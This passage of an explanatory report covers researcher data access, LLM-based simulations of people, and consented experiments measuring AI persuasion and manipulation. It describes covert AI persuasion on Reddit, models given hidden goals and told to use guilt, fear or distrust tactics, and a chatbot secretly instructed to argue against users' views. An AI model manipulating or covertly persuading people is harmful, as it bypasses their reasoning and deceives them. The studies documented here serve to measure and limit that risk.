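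Reddit told Research Live in 2025 that it had refined its automated detection. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced further measures in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land (2026). Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that an "[App]" label began appearing on the profiles of permitted automated accounts on 31 March.

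Reddit also asks some suspicious accounts to prove that a human is using them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes checks such as Face ID or a passkey (a login stored on the user's device) and possible restrictions on accounts that fail. Most users won't be asked. Huffman said the aim was to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

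These measures should make it harder to run thousands of accounts without human help, but they might not have stopped the Zurich team. Its members said they reviewed every comment, so one of them could have passed a face check. The team also delayed its replies to avoid looking suspicious, and writing speed is one of the signals Reddit uses. Slashdot reports that Reddit's policies don't prohibit using AI to write comments, although moderators can ban it in their own forums. Moderators can't use a human check to find out whether the person behind an account wrote the comment or has ever been a trauma counsellor.

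A stricter identity check would also harm some users. Many people discuss abuse, illness or their sexuality on Reddit because nobody there knows who they are. If they had to show identity documents first, some would stop, and a leak could expose the rest.

### Fines for Facebook

In October 2018 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica affair, the maximum under the old data protection law. Facebook's revenue that year was about that much every six minutes. It appealed, then agreed a year later to pay without admitting liability.

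In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook, about a month of the company's revenue. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data, including what apps could learn about them through their friends. Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, supervise outside apps more closely, and have Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Rohit Chopra, who objected that the settlement shielded executives and left intact the business model that had encouraged the violations.

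The FTC's fine was large enough to make a company careful about sharing data. But neither penalty restricted the experiments that Facebook ran on its own users, and both gave it a new reason to refuse researchers' requests for data. A company that can be fined billions for careless sharing, but nothing for refusing to share, will share too little. A regulator that wants independent research therefore has to require some sharing as well as punish careless sharing.

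### A European right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online services to give researchers access to data. The European Commission designates these services, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that are already public, or apply through a regulator for internal data, such as records of which posts users reported.

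The European Commission (2025) published detailed rules for internal data in July 2025, and the application website opened that October. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher considers whether public data would be enough, and if not, applies to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company is based.
2. The regulator in the company's country makes the final decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which handled 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).
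3. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The company can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. The law firm Matheson, in a briefing on Mondaq, adds that a company might also challenge the request under Irish law.
5. The researcher gets access, which can still end if they break the conditions.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also study risks to European society or measures against those risks, show that they need the data they request, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

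Goanta and Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on the day the website opened. They wanted to study whether hidden payments to influencers and political livestreams on TikTok had helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. After about 80 working days, they learned they had failed five of the seven criteria. They worked full time at universities but couldn't prove they were researchers, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. The Dutch regulator had looked at the application first, but its opinion wasn't binding.

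Their account is unusually frank about their mistakes. They had treated the application like a request for a research grant, although it was a legal procedure, and they recommend involving a university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. That seems right, since Cambridge Analytica got its data through an academic. But a university with few lawyers will struggle to meet these demands, and rejecting full-time academics over the language of their paperwork doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

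The first results are poor. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for internal data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, almost a year after the website opened, they had still approved none, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk. It is too early to call the law a failure, because regulators and applicants are both new to the procedure.

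Requests for public data have gone better, at least on some platforms. In notes on another talk, Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The Commission can punish refusals with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The EU's Digital Services Act may become more relevant to AI. In August 2026 the European Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform and ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties that come with designation apply four months after a company is notified, so they should cover both services from around December 2026. Researchers could then ask Reddit how many undisclosed bots it finds and how long they remain active. Researchers have also asked for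 platforms' A/B test records, which would reveal some of the experiments that companies never publish. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine could lead to disputes over how the law applies to conversations that don't involve a search.

### Independence by permission

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook agreed to work with outside academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. This was the project in which volunteers saw less content from politically like-minded sources. The academics took no money from Facebook, registered their plans in advance and had final control over the content of their papers.

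One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes didn't change measurably.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an outsider and described it in *Science* in 2023 as "independence by permission". He considered the research rigorous and the academics honest, but didn't think the arrangement should be a model for the future. Meta's employees handled the raw data, so the academics relied on them to explain what data existed and how the company had produced it. Meta had also chosen to allow the project, and nothing obliged it to allow another.

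A later dispute showed how a company's control of its platform can affect a study's results even when the company doesn't interfere with the analysis. Around the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims about voter fraud. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues argued in *Science* that these changes had reduced misinformation in the feeds of the control group, which used the usual algorithm. The experiment might therefore have made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

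Suppose 4% of posts in the normal ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 5% in a chronological feed. Switching to the chronological feed raises the share by a quarter. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%, the same switch raises it by two-thirds. Both comparisons are accurate, but someone who wants to know how the algorithm works in an ordinary month needs the one from before the emergency.

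The original researchers stood by their results and pointed out that they had warned readers that a different algorithm might have had different effects. The critics object to using the results to draw conclusions about Facebook's normal algorithm. They haven't shown that the experiment was wrong about the feeds people saw that autumn, or that political attitudes would have changed without the emergency measures. The academics could have addressed the objection more fully with a dated list of every relevant change, but only Meta could have provided a complete one.

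### Outside tests of AI systems

People who test AI systems from outside face the same problem. A researcher with an ordinary account can ask a chatbot thousands of questions, but usually can't see how other people use it or whether the company has changed the model or its instructions during the test. If a company makes its chatbot more cautious for the month before an election, a test of political persuasion run that month may give a reassuring result that no longer holds after the election.

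Testers also risk losing their accounts, because a serious test for dangerous behaviour can look like misuse. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules on disclosing their findings. Such a promise would have fitted the NYU team's case, although a company would still need a way to tell researchers from people who only claim to be researchers.

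An AI company that wants outsiders to trust a test should agree in writing to keep the model fixed or disclose every change, and to let the testers publish without its approval. It should also let them check a sample of its data against another source, since an honest mistake like the one in Social Science One's data can mislead researchers for a year or more. The company can still choose friendlier testers next time. Only a legal right of access removes that power, and Europe's experience suggests that such a right will be of little use unless regulators have enough staff and are patient with academics' paperwork.

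## AI simulations of people and their networks

Researchers who can't get a platform's data, or permission to experiment on its users, can simulate the users instead. A language model stands in for each user, so no real person has posts removed from their feed or confides in a fake trauma counsellor. How well this substitutes for studying real people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them, and making the simulations realistic requires personal data.

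### How a simulation works

A typical simulation has four steps:

1. Researchers collect information about a person, which can be anything from an age and a region to a two-hour interview or a history of posts.
2. They put it in a language model's prompt and tell the model to respond as that person. Some also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples of what people said or wrote.
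3. They ask the model a survey question, or show it a post and ask for a reply.
4. In a simulated network, software passes each agent's messages to its contacts, updates every agent's memory and starts the next round.

A *digital twin* is an agent built from one person's data that predicts or imitates what that person would say or do. Other agents represent only a type of person, such as a retired teacher in Ohio.

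Early work aimed mainly at believable characters. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a virtual town whose residents had memories and made plans. To test them, 100 people compared interview answers from several versions of the same character, including one written by a human. Simulations have since grown much larger, and *S²-MAS* (2026) includes 500 million personas. But a simulation's size and the believability of its characters do not show that its agents behave like real people.

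### Agents built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with the people they represented. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, took part in five experiments and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

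The results below come from a 2026 revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy is the share of survey questions on which a method's answer matched the person's. The researchers hid the answer to each question from the agents and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
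| Agent given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Agent given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent given both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Other papers often cite an earlier version's finding that the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. That figure sounds better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% (59.3/79.5) on the same scale. The best agents in the table closed about two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

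The agents still got 67.1% of answers right after a random 80% of the interview transcript was removed. The remaining text was about 1,300 words long. Many people have written more than that online, though posts are rarely as revealing as answers to an interviewer.

The extra information didn't help in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents given both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average when predicting people's choices. Guessing the average choice was off by 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money.

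The study handled consent well. Stanford's review board approved it, and participants gave informed consent, knew that the interviewer was an AI and received $60 for the interview and first round of tests. The consent terms allow only academic researchers to use the data, and the team has not released the interviews or the agents built from them. The remaining problem is that people who agree to be simulated cannot know what a later model will infer from their transcripts, and the team has since run the 2024 interviews through a newer model. A right to withdraw the transcript would therefore matter more here than in an ordinary survey.

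### Five distortions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Agents given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Hundreds of personal answers therefore made the twins almost no more accurate. Those answers did help to tell people apart, but the average correlation between twins' and people's answers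 rose only from 0.145 to 0.20.

The researchers identified five distortions:

- *Too little individuality.* Twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- *Stereotyping.* Twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic agents than to those of their owners.
- *Unequal accuracy.* Twins worked better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- *Ideological bias.* Twins trusted both people and technology more than their owners did. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
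- *Excessive rationality.* Twins knew facts that their owners didn't and avoided some common errors of judgment.

The twins' averages also differed from the real people's by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that this is about as inaccurate as a survey of ten people.

These results are much worse than Park and colleagues', probably because the tasks were different. Park's best agents predicted answers to an attitude survey after seeing the person's other answers to the same survey, while Peng's twins faced unfamiliar studies. The choice of model may also matter, although several newer models that Peng and colleagues tried did no better than GPT-4.1, which they used for most of their work. Park and colleagues looked for similar distortions and found that interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of the eight they measured but eliminated none. The eighth, excessive rationality,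 did not improve.

Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. The study began before the company existed, but the revision began afterward. That isn't a reason to dismiss the results, which include many failures. Together, the two studies suggest that a well-informed agent can predict many of a person's stated opinions but is much less reliable at predicting what the person would do in a new situation.

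### Imitating users and their network

Social media simulations need agents that write like particular users. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tried to imitate people who reply to politicians on X. They compared each generated reply with the real one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording.

| | English | German |
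|---|---|---|
| Model given examples in its prompt | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.239 | 0.021 |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal in English but hardly at all in German. Another model predicted whether a user would reply to a post, with 98% accuracy in English and 71% in German, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even the English figure needs caution, because the researchers counted every unanswered post as one the user had chosen to ignore, though the user may never have seen it. The researchers used a small language model, and a larger one might do better, but they are right to advise testing a simulation in the setting where it will be used.

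Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, simulated how opinions changed in two real Twitter networks, one of about 700 users discussing COVID-19 and one of about 500 discussing the 2020 US election. They copied the pattern of who mentioned whom and gave each user's agent traits estimated from that user's tweets, such as stubbornness and emotional tone. In each round, an agent saw its contacts' opinions and updated its own, on a scale from −1 to 1. They set up the agents using data from the first 70% of the period and tried to predict opinions in the rest.

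The agents' average error was 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election. The best older model, in which people move towards the average of contacts they already roughly agree with, had errors of 0.309 and 0.312. When the researchers hid the contacts' opinions and posts from the agents, the errors rose to 0.255 and 0.195, still below the older model's. Much of the accuracy came from information about each user rather than from simulating how users influence each other.

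There are two other reasons for doubt. The researchers measured opinion by how positive a tweet sounded, so a furious defence of vaccines could count as opposition. Their language model, Mistral-7B, came out in 2023, so its training text probably covered how the pandemic and the election turned out.

### Why matching an average isn't enough

Language models can match averages well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 put about 3% of answers to new survey questions in the wrong category overall. But many uses of simulation depend on predicting the effects of a change, which is a different ability.

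Suppose 60% of adults in a town get a flu vaccine. In one simulation, every adult is undecided and has a 60% chance of getting the vaccine. In another, the 60% who live near the clinic always get it, and the 40% who live too far away never do. Both simulations match the town's figure. The council must choose between sending reminders and running a mobile clinic. In the first simulation, reminders could persuade many people. In the second, they achieve nothing, while a mobile clinic could reach everyone who missed out. The council can't tell from the 60% figure which simulation is right, but it could find out by sending reminders to a random half of the town and comparing the vaccination rates of the two halves.

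Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. They reviewed simulations that use language models and found that researchers often judged them by whether the behaviour looked plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism they wanted to study.

They also warn that a model may repeat published findings from its training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this with the *default effect*, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one. A simulation that reproduces famous results may therefore show only that the model memorized them.

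Network simulations can also leave out the mechanism that an intervention would change. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* points out that many real interventions work through rules, incentives or what a platform shows people. A simulation in which agents only exchange messages has no ranking algorithm to adjust. A researcher can tell the agents to imagine a different feed, but that mostly tests how the model interprets the instruction.

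Park and colleagues did test interventions, using their five experiments. The simulated effects were larger where the real ones were larger, with a correlation of 0.92, which is encouraging even for so few experiments. But the best agents exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an effect inflated that much would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. In one experiment, the real effect was close to zero, at 0.04 standard deviations, but agents given only demographic information showed a clear effect of 0.23, and agents given only survey answers showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

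### Sparing people from experiments

Simulation could not have replaced Facebook's emotion experiment, even though it seems to offer a way to study harmful situations without harming anybody. The experiment's largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, smaller than any in Park's five experiments and far smaller than the agents' errors. A simulation might have predicted that gloomy feeds have a large effect, or that they cheer people up, and nobody could have known which prediction to believe without running the experiment.

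Simulation is most tempting when an experiment would be too cruel to run, but then there is no real result to check the simulation against. Researchers can test the agents on milder experiments and hope their accuracy carries over, but Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tracked people less well on political questions and on questions where people want to look good. Many of the experiments that ethics boards worry about involve politics or the desire to look good.

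Simulation can still spare people some discomfort. If agents misread an instruction or all give the same answer, the researcher can fix the design before recruiting anyone. Fewer people then sit through a useless study, and those who take part in the final study can still consent to it.

### Realism or privacy

Münker and colleagues describe a dilemma. Researchers could protect privacy by inventing the users they simulate, but then they couldn't show that the simulation is realistic, because that requires comparing agents with data from real individuals. If invented users did pass such a test, they would again be close replicas of real people.

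The team chose to use public posts for realism. They acknowledge that the users who wrote the posts had not explicitly agreed to be imitated, and that a model imitating someone could produce convincing fake posts in that person's name. They therefore decided to publish only totals and keep the data and individual models private, although they also promise in the paper to release the datasets. Withholding the data and models protects users but prevents other researchers from checking the results.

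Park and colleagues got realistic data on individuals, with their consent, by paying them for a few hours of their time. This is harder for a network because each connection involves two people. If 80% of users agree to take part and decide independently, both people have agreed for only 64% of connections. If half agree, the figure is 25%. A researcher who leaves out everyone else loses the remaining connections, which is one reason to download public posts instead.

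In practice, nobody consents for the people in those posts. Berjawi and colleagues took their tweets from Kaggle datasets and could estimate a user's stubbornness without contacting them. The US exemption for research on public records makes more sense for counting what people said than for a model that can generate new statements in their place. A reasonable compromise would be to ask before building a twin of a particular person, and to represent everyone else in the network with agents that each blend several similar users. The simulation would lose some accuracy, which researchers could measure by building both kinds of agent for volunteers who consent and comparing the results.

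### When a simulated public replaces a real one

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports a simulation of how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, using agents based on an international survey. Such a simulation could help officials spot a confusing passage before they consult anyone, but it becomes a problem if they decide they no longer need to consult people.

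People whom models represent badly are the most likely to lose out. Peng's twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, who often depend most on public services. Agents also give too few extreme answers. The answers of Park's demographic agents had only 70% of the spread of real answers. Suppose a town of 100,000 adults is considering closing a library, opinions follow a bell curve, and 4,800 people are strongly opposed. With the same average but 70% of the spread, a simulation would show about 900 strong opponents. With the spread of the agents that were given interviews and surveys, it would show about 2,800.

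Better agents would fix that number but not the whole problem. At a real meeting, someone might mention that the library is the only warm place in the area where a disabled neighbour can use a computer. A simulated resident can produce a similar remark, but there is no real neighbour for officials to visit, and the simulated resident can't vote them out if they ignore the remark. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, argue that simulated publics should supplement participation and never replace it.

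### A patient's twin

Bonagiri and colleagues define a *cognitive digital twin* as a model of how a particular person thinks, used to predict them or act for them. They propose several safeguards for risky uses. In their invented example, which is good for testing these safeguards, Diego is receiving treatment for depression and anxiety. His clinic builds a twin from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use, and his care team tries changes to his treatment on the twin first.

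Diego would give separate permission for data collection, modelling, simulation and sharing. This is much better than one signature on a hospital form, because agreeing to sleep tracking doesn't mean agreeing to a model of your mind. But he needs the clinic's help and may worry that refusing would annoy his therapist, so the clinic has to offer equally good care without the twin. He also can't consent for his family, and the twin needs some idea of how they behave to predict whether involving them would help.

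An insurer might want the twin to predict whether Diego will keep taking his medication. Contracts, access controls and logs could enforce purpose limits by stopping the clinic from sharing the twin. But the insurer could still build its own twin, which Bonagiri and colleagues call a *shadow twin*, from data it buys elsewhere. Preventing that requires a law that applies to the insurer.

*Contestability.* Diego says that involving his family would be harmful, but the twin predicts that it would help. He should be able to challenge the prediction without proving a technical fault. The proposal gives him a way to object but doesn't settle whether his account or the twin's prediction should guide his care. It should normally be his account, because twins' answers correspond only weakly to their owners'. Another risk is that his therapist will treat the disagreement as a symptom. If the twin predicts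 that he will drop out, staff may become guarded with him, which may lead him to leave.

If Diego recovers, a twin trained on his worst year becomes a poor guide to him, and the clinic should shut it down. That is easy if the twin is a file of notes added to a prompt, but removing one patient from a model fine-tuned on hundreds is much harder. Deleting the twin also doesn't undo its influence on his medical record, so the clinic should mark which decisions relied on the twin.

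The safeguards would help Diego a lot if the clinic is honest and he knows the twin exists. The second condition is easy to overlook because he never uses the system himself. Ordinary research ethics may not protect him if either condition fails, since a clinic that simulates a patient to plan treatment can say it isn't doing research.

### Companies that sell simulated people

Businesses are going ahead with simulations before the validation problems are solved. Peng and colleagues report that Simile recently raised $100 million and that several startups selling synthetic data are valued at around $1 billion. Market research is an obvious use, since a company can question simulated customers overnight. Simile can't use the Stanford interviews for this because the participants agreed only to academic research.

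Some platforms let users' AI twins talk to each other to estimate whether the users would get on. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested the idea with recordings of video calls between strangers. They built twins of 710 people from their other calls and had the twins act out 355 real first meetings. A model that read the simulated conversations predicted how much the pairs had liked each other with a correlation of 0.277, not far below the 0.321 it reached with the real conversations. But a simple formula based on questionnaires and people's past ratings reached 0.330 without any conversation, and combining the two approaches did somewhat better.

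When the twins rated their partners on their owners' behalf, their ratings correctly showed which of the two people liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs. Training the twins to sound like their owners made the predictions worse. This is a warning for customers, who will probably find a twin convincing if it talks like them.

Anyone buying a simulation should ask how well it predicts answers to new questions, compared with agents given only demographics and with always guessing the most common answer. An accuracy of 75% is little improvement when a model with no information about the customers gets 73%.

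### Testing a deceptive message

Suppose a health agency writes 100 versions of a message about vaccines, shows them to simulated parents and keeps the version that makes the most parents book an appointment. An anti-vaccine group can use the same software and change only the score, so that it keeps the version that makes the most parents cancel. The Zurich team's system already did something similar on a small scale, when a model chose the most promising of 16 drafts before anyone on Reddit saw it.

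Errors in today's simulations may hinder the deceptive campaign less than the honest one. The agency has to know how large the benefit is and whether the message frightens some group of parents away from doctors. The people running the deceptive campaign only need to know which lie works best, and simulated effects can be in the right order even when they are several times too large. Park's five experiments give some support to this, though the comparison was between different experiments rather than different versions of a message.

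A campaign that tests lies on simulated people is also less likely to be caught than one that tests them on real people, who might complain to a journalist or a platform. An ethics board may also see no human subjects to protect.

Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want regulators to treat dual use as normal rather than as a rare abuse. They add that a more accurate twin can be more dangerous if it reveals which fears move a person or when that person is too tired to argue. Ye and colleagues conclude that only a twin's owner should control it. That is a good rule for twins of particular people, and keeping individual models private, as Münker's team decided to do, helps enforce it.

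Simulations of whole populations are much harder to restrict. Companies that sell them could ask customers what they are testing and refuse deceptive campaigns, but the European simulator runs on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual records.

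## Measuring AI persuasion with participants' consent

Simulated people can't show how easily a chatbot changes a real person's mind, so researchers still have to test persuasion on real people. The Zurich team believed a realistic test needed people who didn't know they were being tested. People who know they are in a study may be guarded or say what they think the researchers want to hear. Volunteers may also differ from everyone else, and a survey makes them pay attention to messages they would normally skip.

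This is the main scientific argument for covert research, but consent causes only some of these problems. Asking for it can make people guarded and put others off taking part, but participants pay unusual attention because the task is artificial. If the task causes most of the distortion, researchers can make a study much more realistic by changing the task, and still ask for consent first.

### Political arguments with paid volunteers

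In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk about politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone gave informed consent. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation had seven exchanges and lasted nine minutes.

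Across the versions tested, a conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. The journal manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports an effect of 8.5 points without tailoring, so tailoring made the models about 5% more persuasive. The Zurich team studied the same question by guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics, but its estimate was too imprecise to use. In the *Levers* study, participants supplied the information themselves, and there were enough of them to detect a small effect.

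Fact-checking software also rated about 19% of the models' 466,769 claims, or nearly 90,000, as inaccurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. But a model that the researchers told to use made-up information was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. This is some evidence against lying as the explanation for the Reddit results, though invented statistics may persuade people differently from invented life stories.

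People who consent to hear a political argument may not have consented to being misinformed. Researchers should send participants corrections afterwards, particularly when they have asked the model to make things up.

### AI against champion debaters

The Reddit experiment compared AI replies with whatever human members happened to write. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a much fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI partner. Each person talked to one partner at a time, so crowded discussions couldn't distort the result.

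The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders were professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. There were also the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

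| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. It may have helped a little, but chance could explain the improvement.

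AI's main advantage seems to be speed. Its average message had 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so they might do somewhat better in an ordinary chat app.

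AI was also better at getting people to donate. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers asked people for their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could easily be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That is reasonable for the part of the effect that lasted, but some of the much larger part that disappeared could still have been politeness.

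Participants had consented to the study but didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Withholding that fact gave the researchers much of the "unaware setting" the Zurich team wanted, and they didn't need to experiment on anyone who hadn't signed up.

### Testing for manipulation

Persuasion is any influence on belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by making them feel guilty or rushing them into a decision. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, whose ethics committee oversaw the study.

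They measured a model's *propensity*, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its *efficacy*, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it.

Participants gave an initial opinion and were then randomly assigned to one of three conditions. Some read a set of cards that favoured one side. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information.

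The cards make this a demanding control. In the political experiments described above, the control group heard no argument, so the effect of a conversation included the effect of the information in it. Here everyone received one-sided information, and the researchers measured what a conversation added to it.

Participants then made choices that seemed to involve real money:

| Subject | What the model argued for | What people could do |
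|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Supporting or opposing a policy | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | A safe fund or a risky one | Invest a bonus that might double, stay the same or halve |
| Health | One of two food supplements | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented. In the policy experiment, participants had to stay in the browser window so they couldn't look the groups up. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to show they had understood it.

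A quiz is a good idea, since many people would scroll past a paragraph of text. It works best for the invented products, because someone who learns that a fund doesn't exist can't lose money on it later. But the policies were real, so someone the model turned against a national minimum wage may still oppose it after learning about the experiment.

AI had the clearest effects in finance, where both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing people's minds and getting them to invest. It was least effective in health, where people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to become surer of their view than people who read the cards. The health cards looked like customer reviews, which may have been more convincing than the model. People in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in nearly every comparison, so a company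 can't assume that a result from the UK holds in India.

### Why more manipulation didn't mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. But the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds.

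One reason is that efficacy includes honest persuasion. Both versions could give people facts and answer their questions, and the measure can't distinguish people persuaded by good evidence from people persuaded by guilt.

The tactics also differed in how well they seemed to work. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people distrust the world around them were associated with more. These effects can cancel out. In an invented example, honest argument changes 20 minds in every 100. A manipulative version uses guilt on 30 people, which lowers their chance of changing their minds to 15%, uses distrust on another 30, which raises it to 25%, and argues honestly with the other 40. It also changes 20 minds (4.5 + 7.5 + 8), even though it tried to manipulate 60 of the 100 people.

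The correlations don't prove that guilt backfires. A model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting, and that person would probably have kept their opinion anyway. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the individual tactics.

The study could also have missed a modest advantage for manipulation. Each version of the model talked to roughly 1,100 people about policy, and only about half of them started out on the opposite side. With groups that small, a test would often miss a difference of less than about 8 percentage points in the share who switched sides.

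Counting tactics is still worthwhile. A model that tries to frighten people into a decision treats them badly even if they ignore it, and a developer can count such attempts without waiting to see whether anyone is harmed. But the count doesn't show how much the model influences people.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In all these experiments, people discussed a subject that the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Their study is the closest anyone has come to covert persuasion with consent.

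They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment:

- 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
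- 1,106 got an ordinary chatbot.
- 632 got an ordinary chatbot and then, after eight weeks, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

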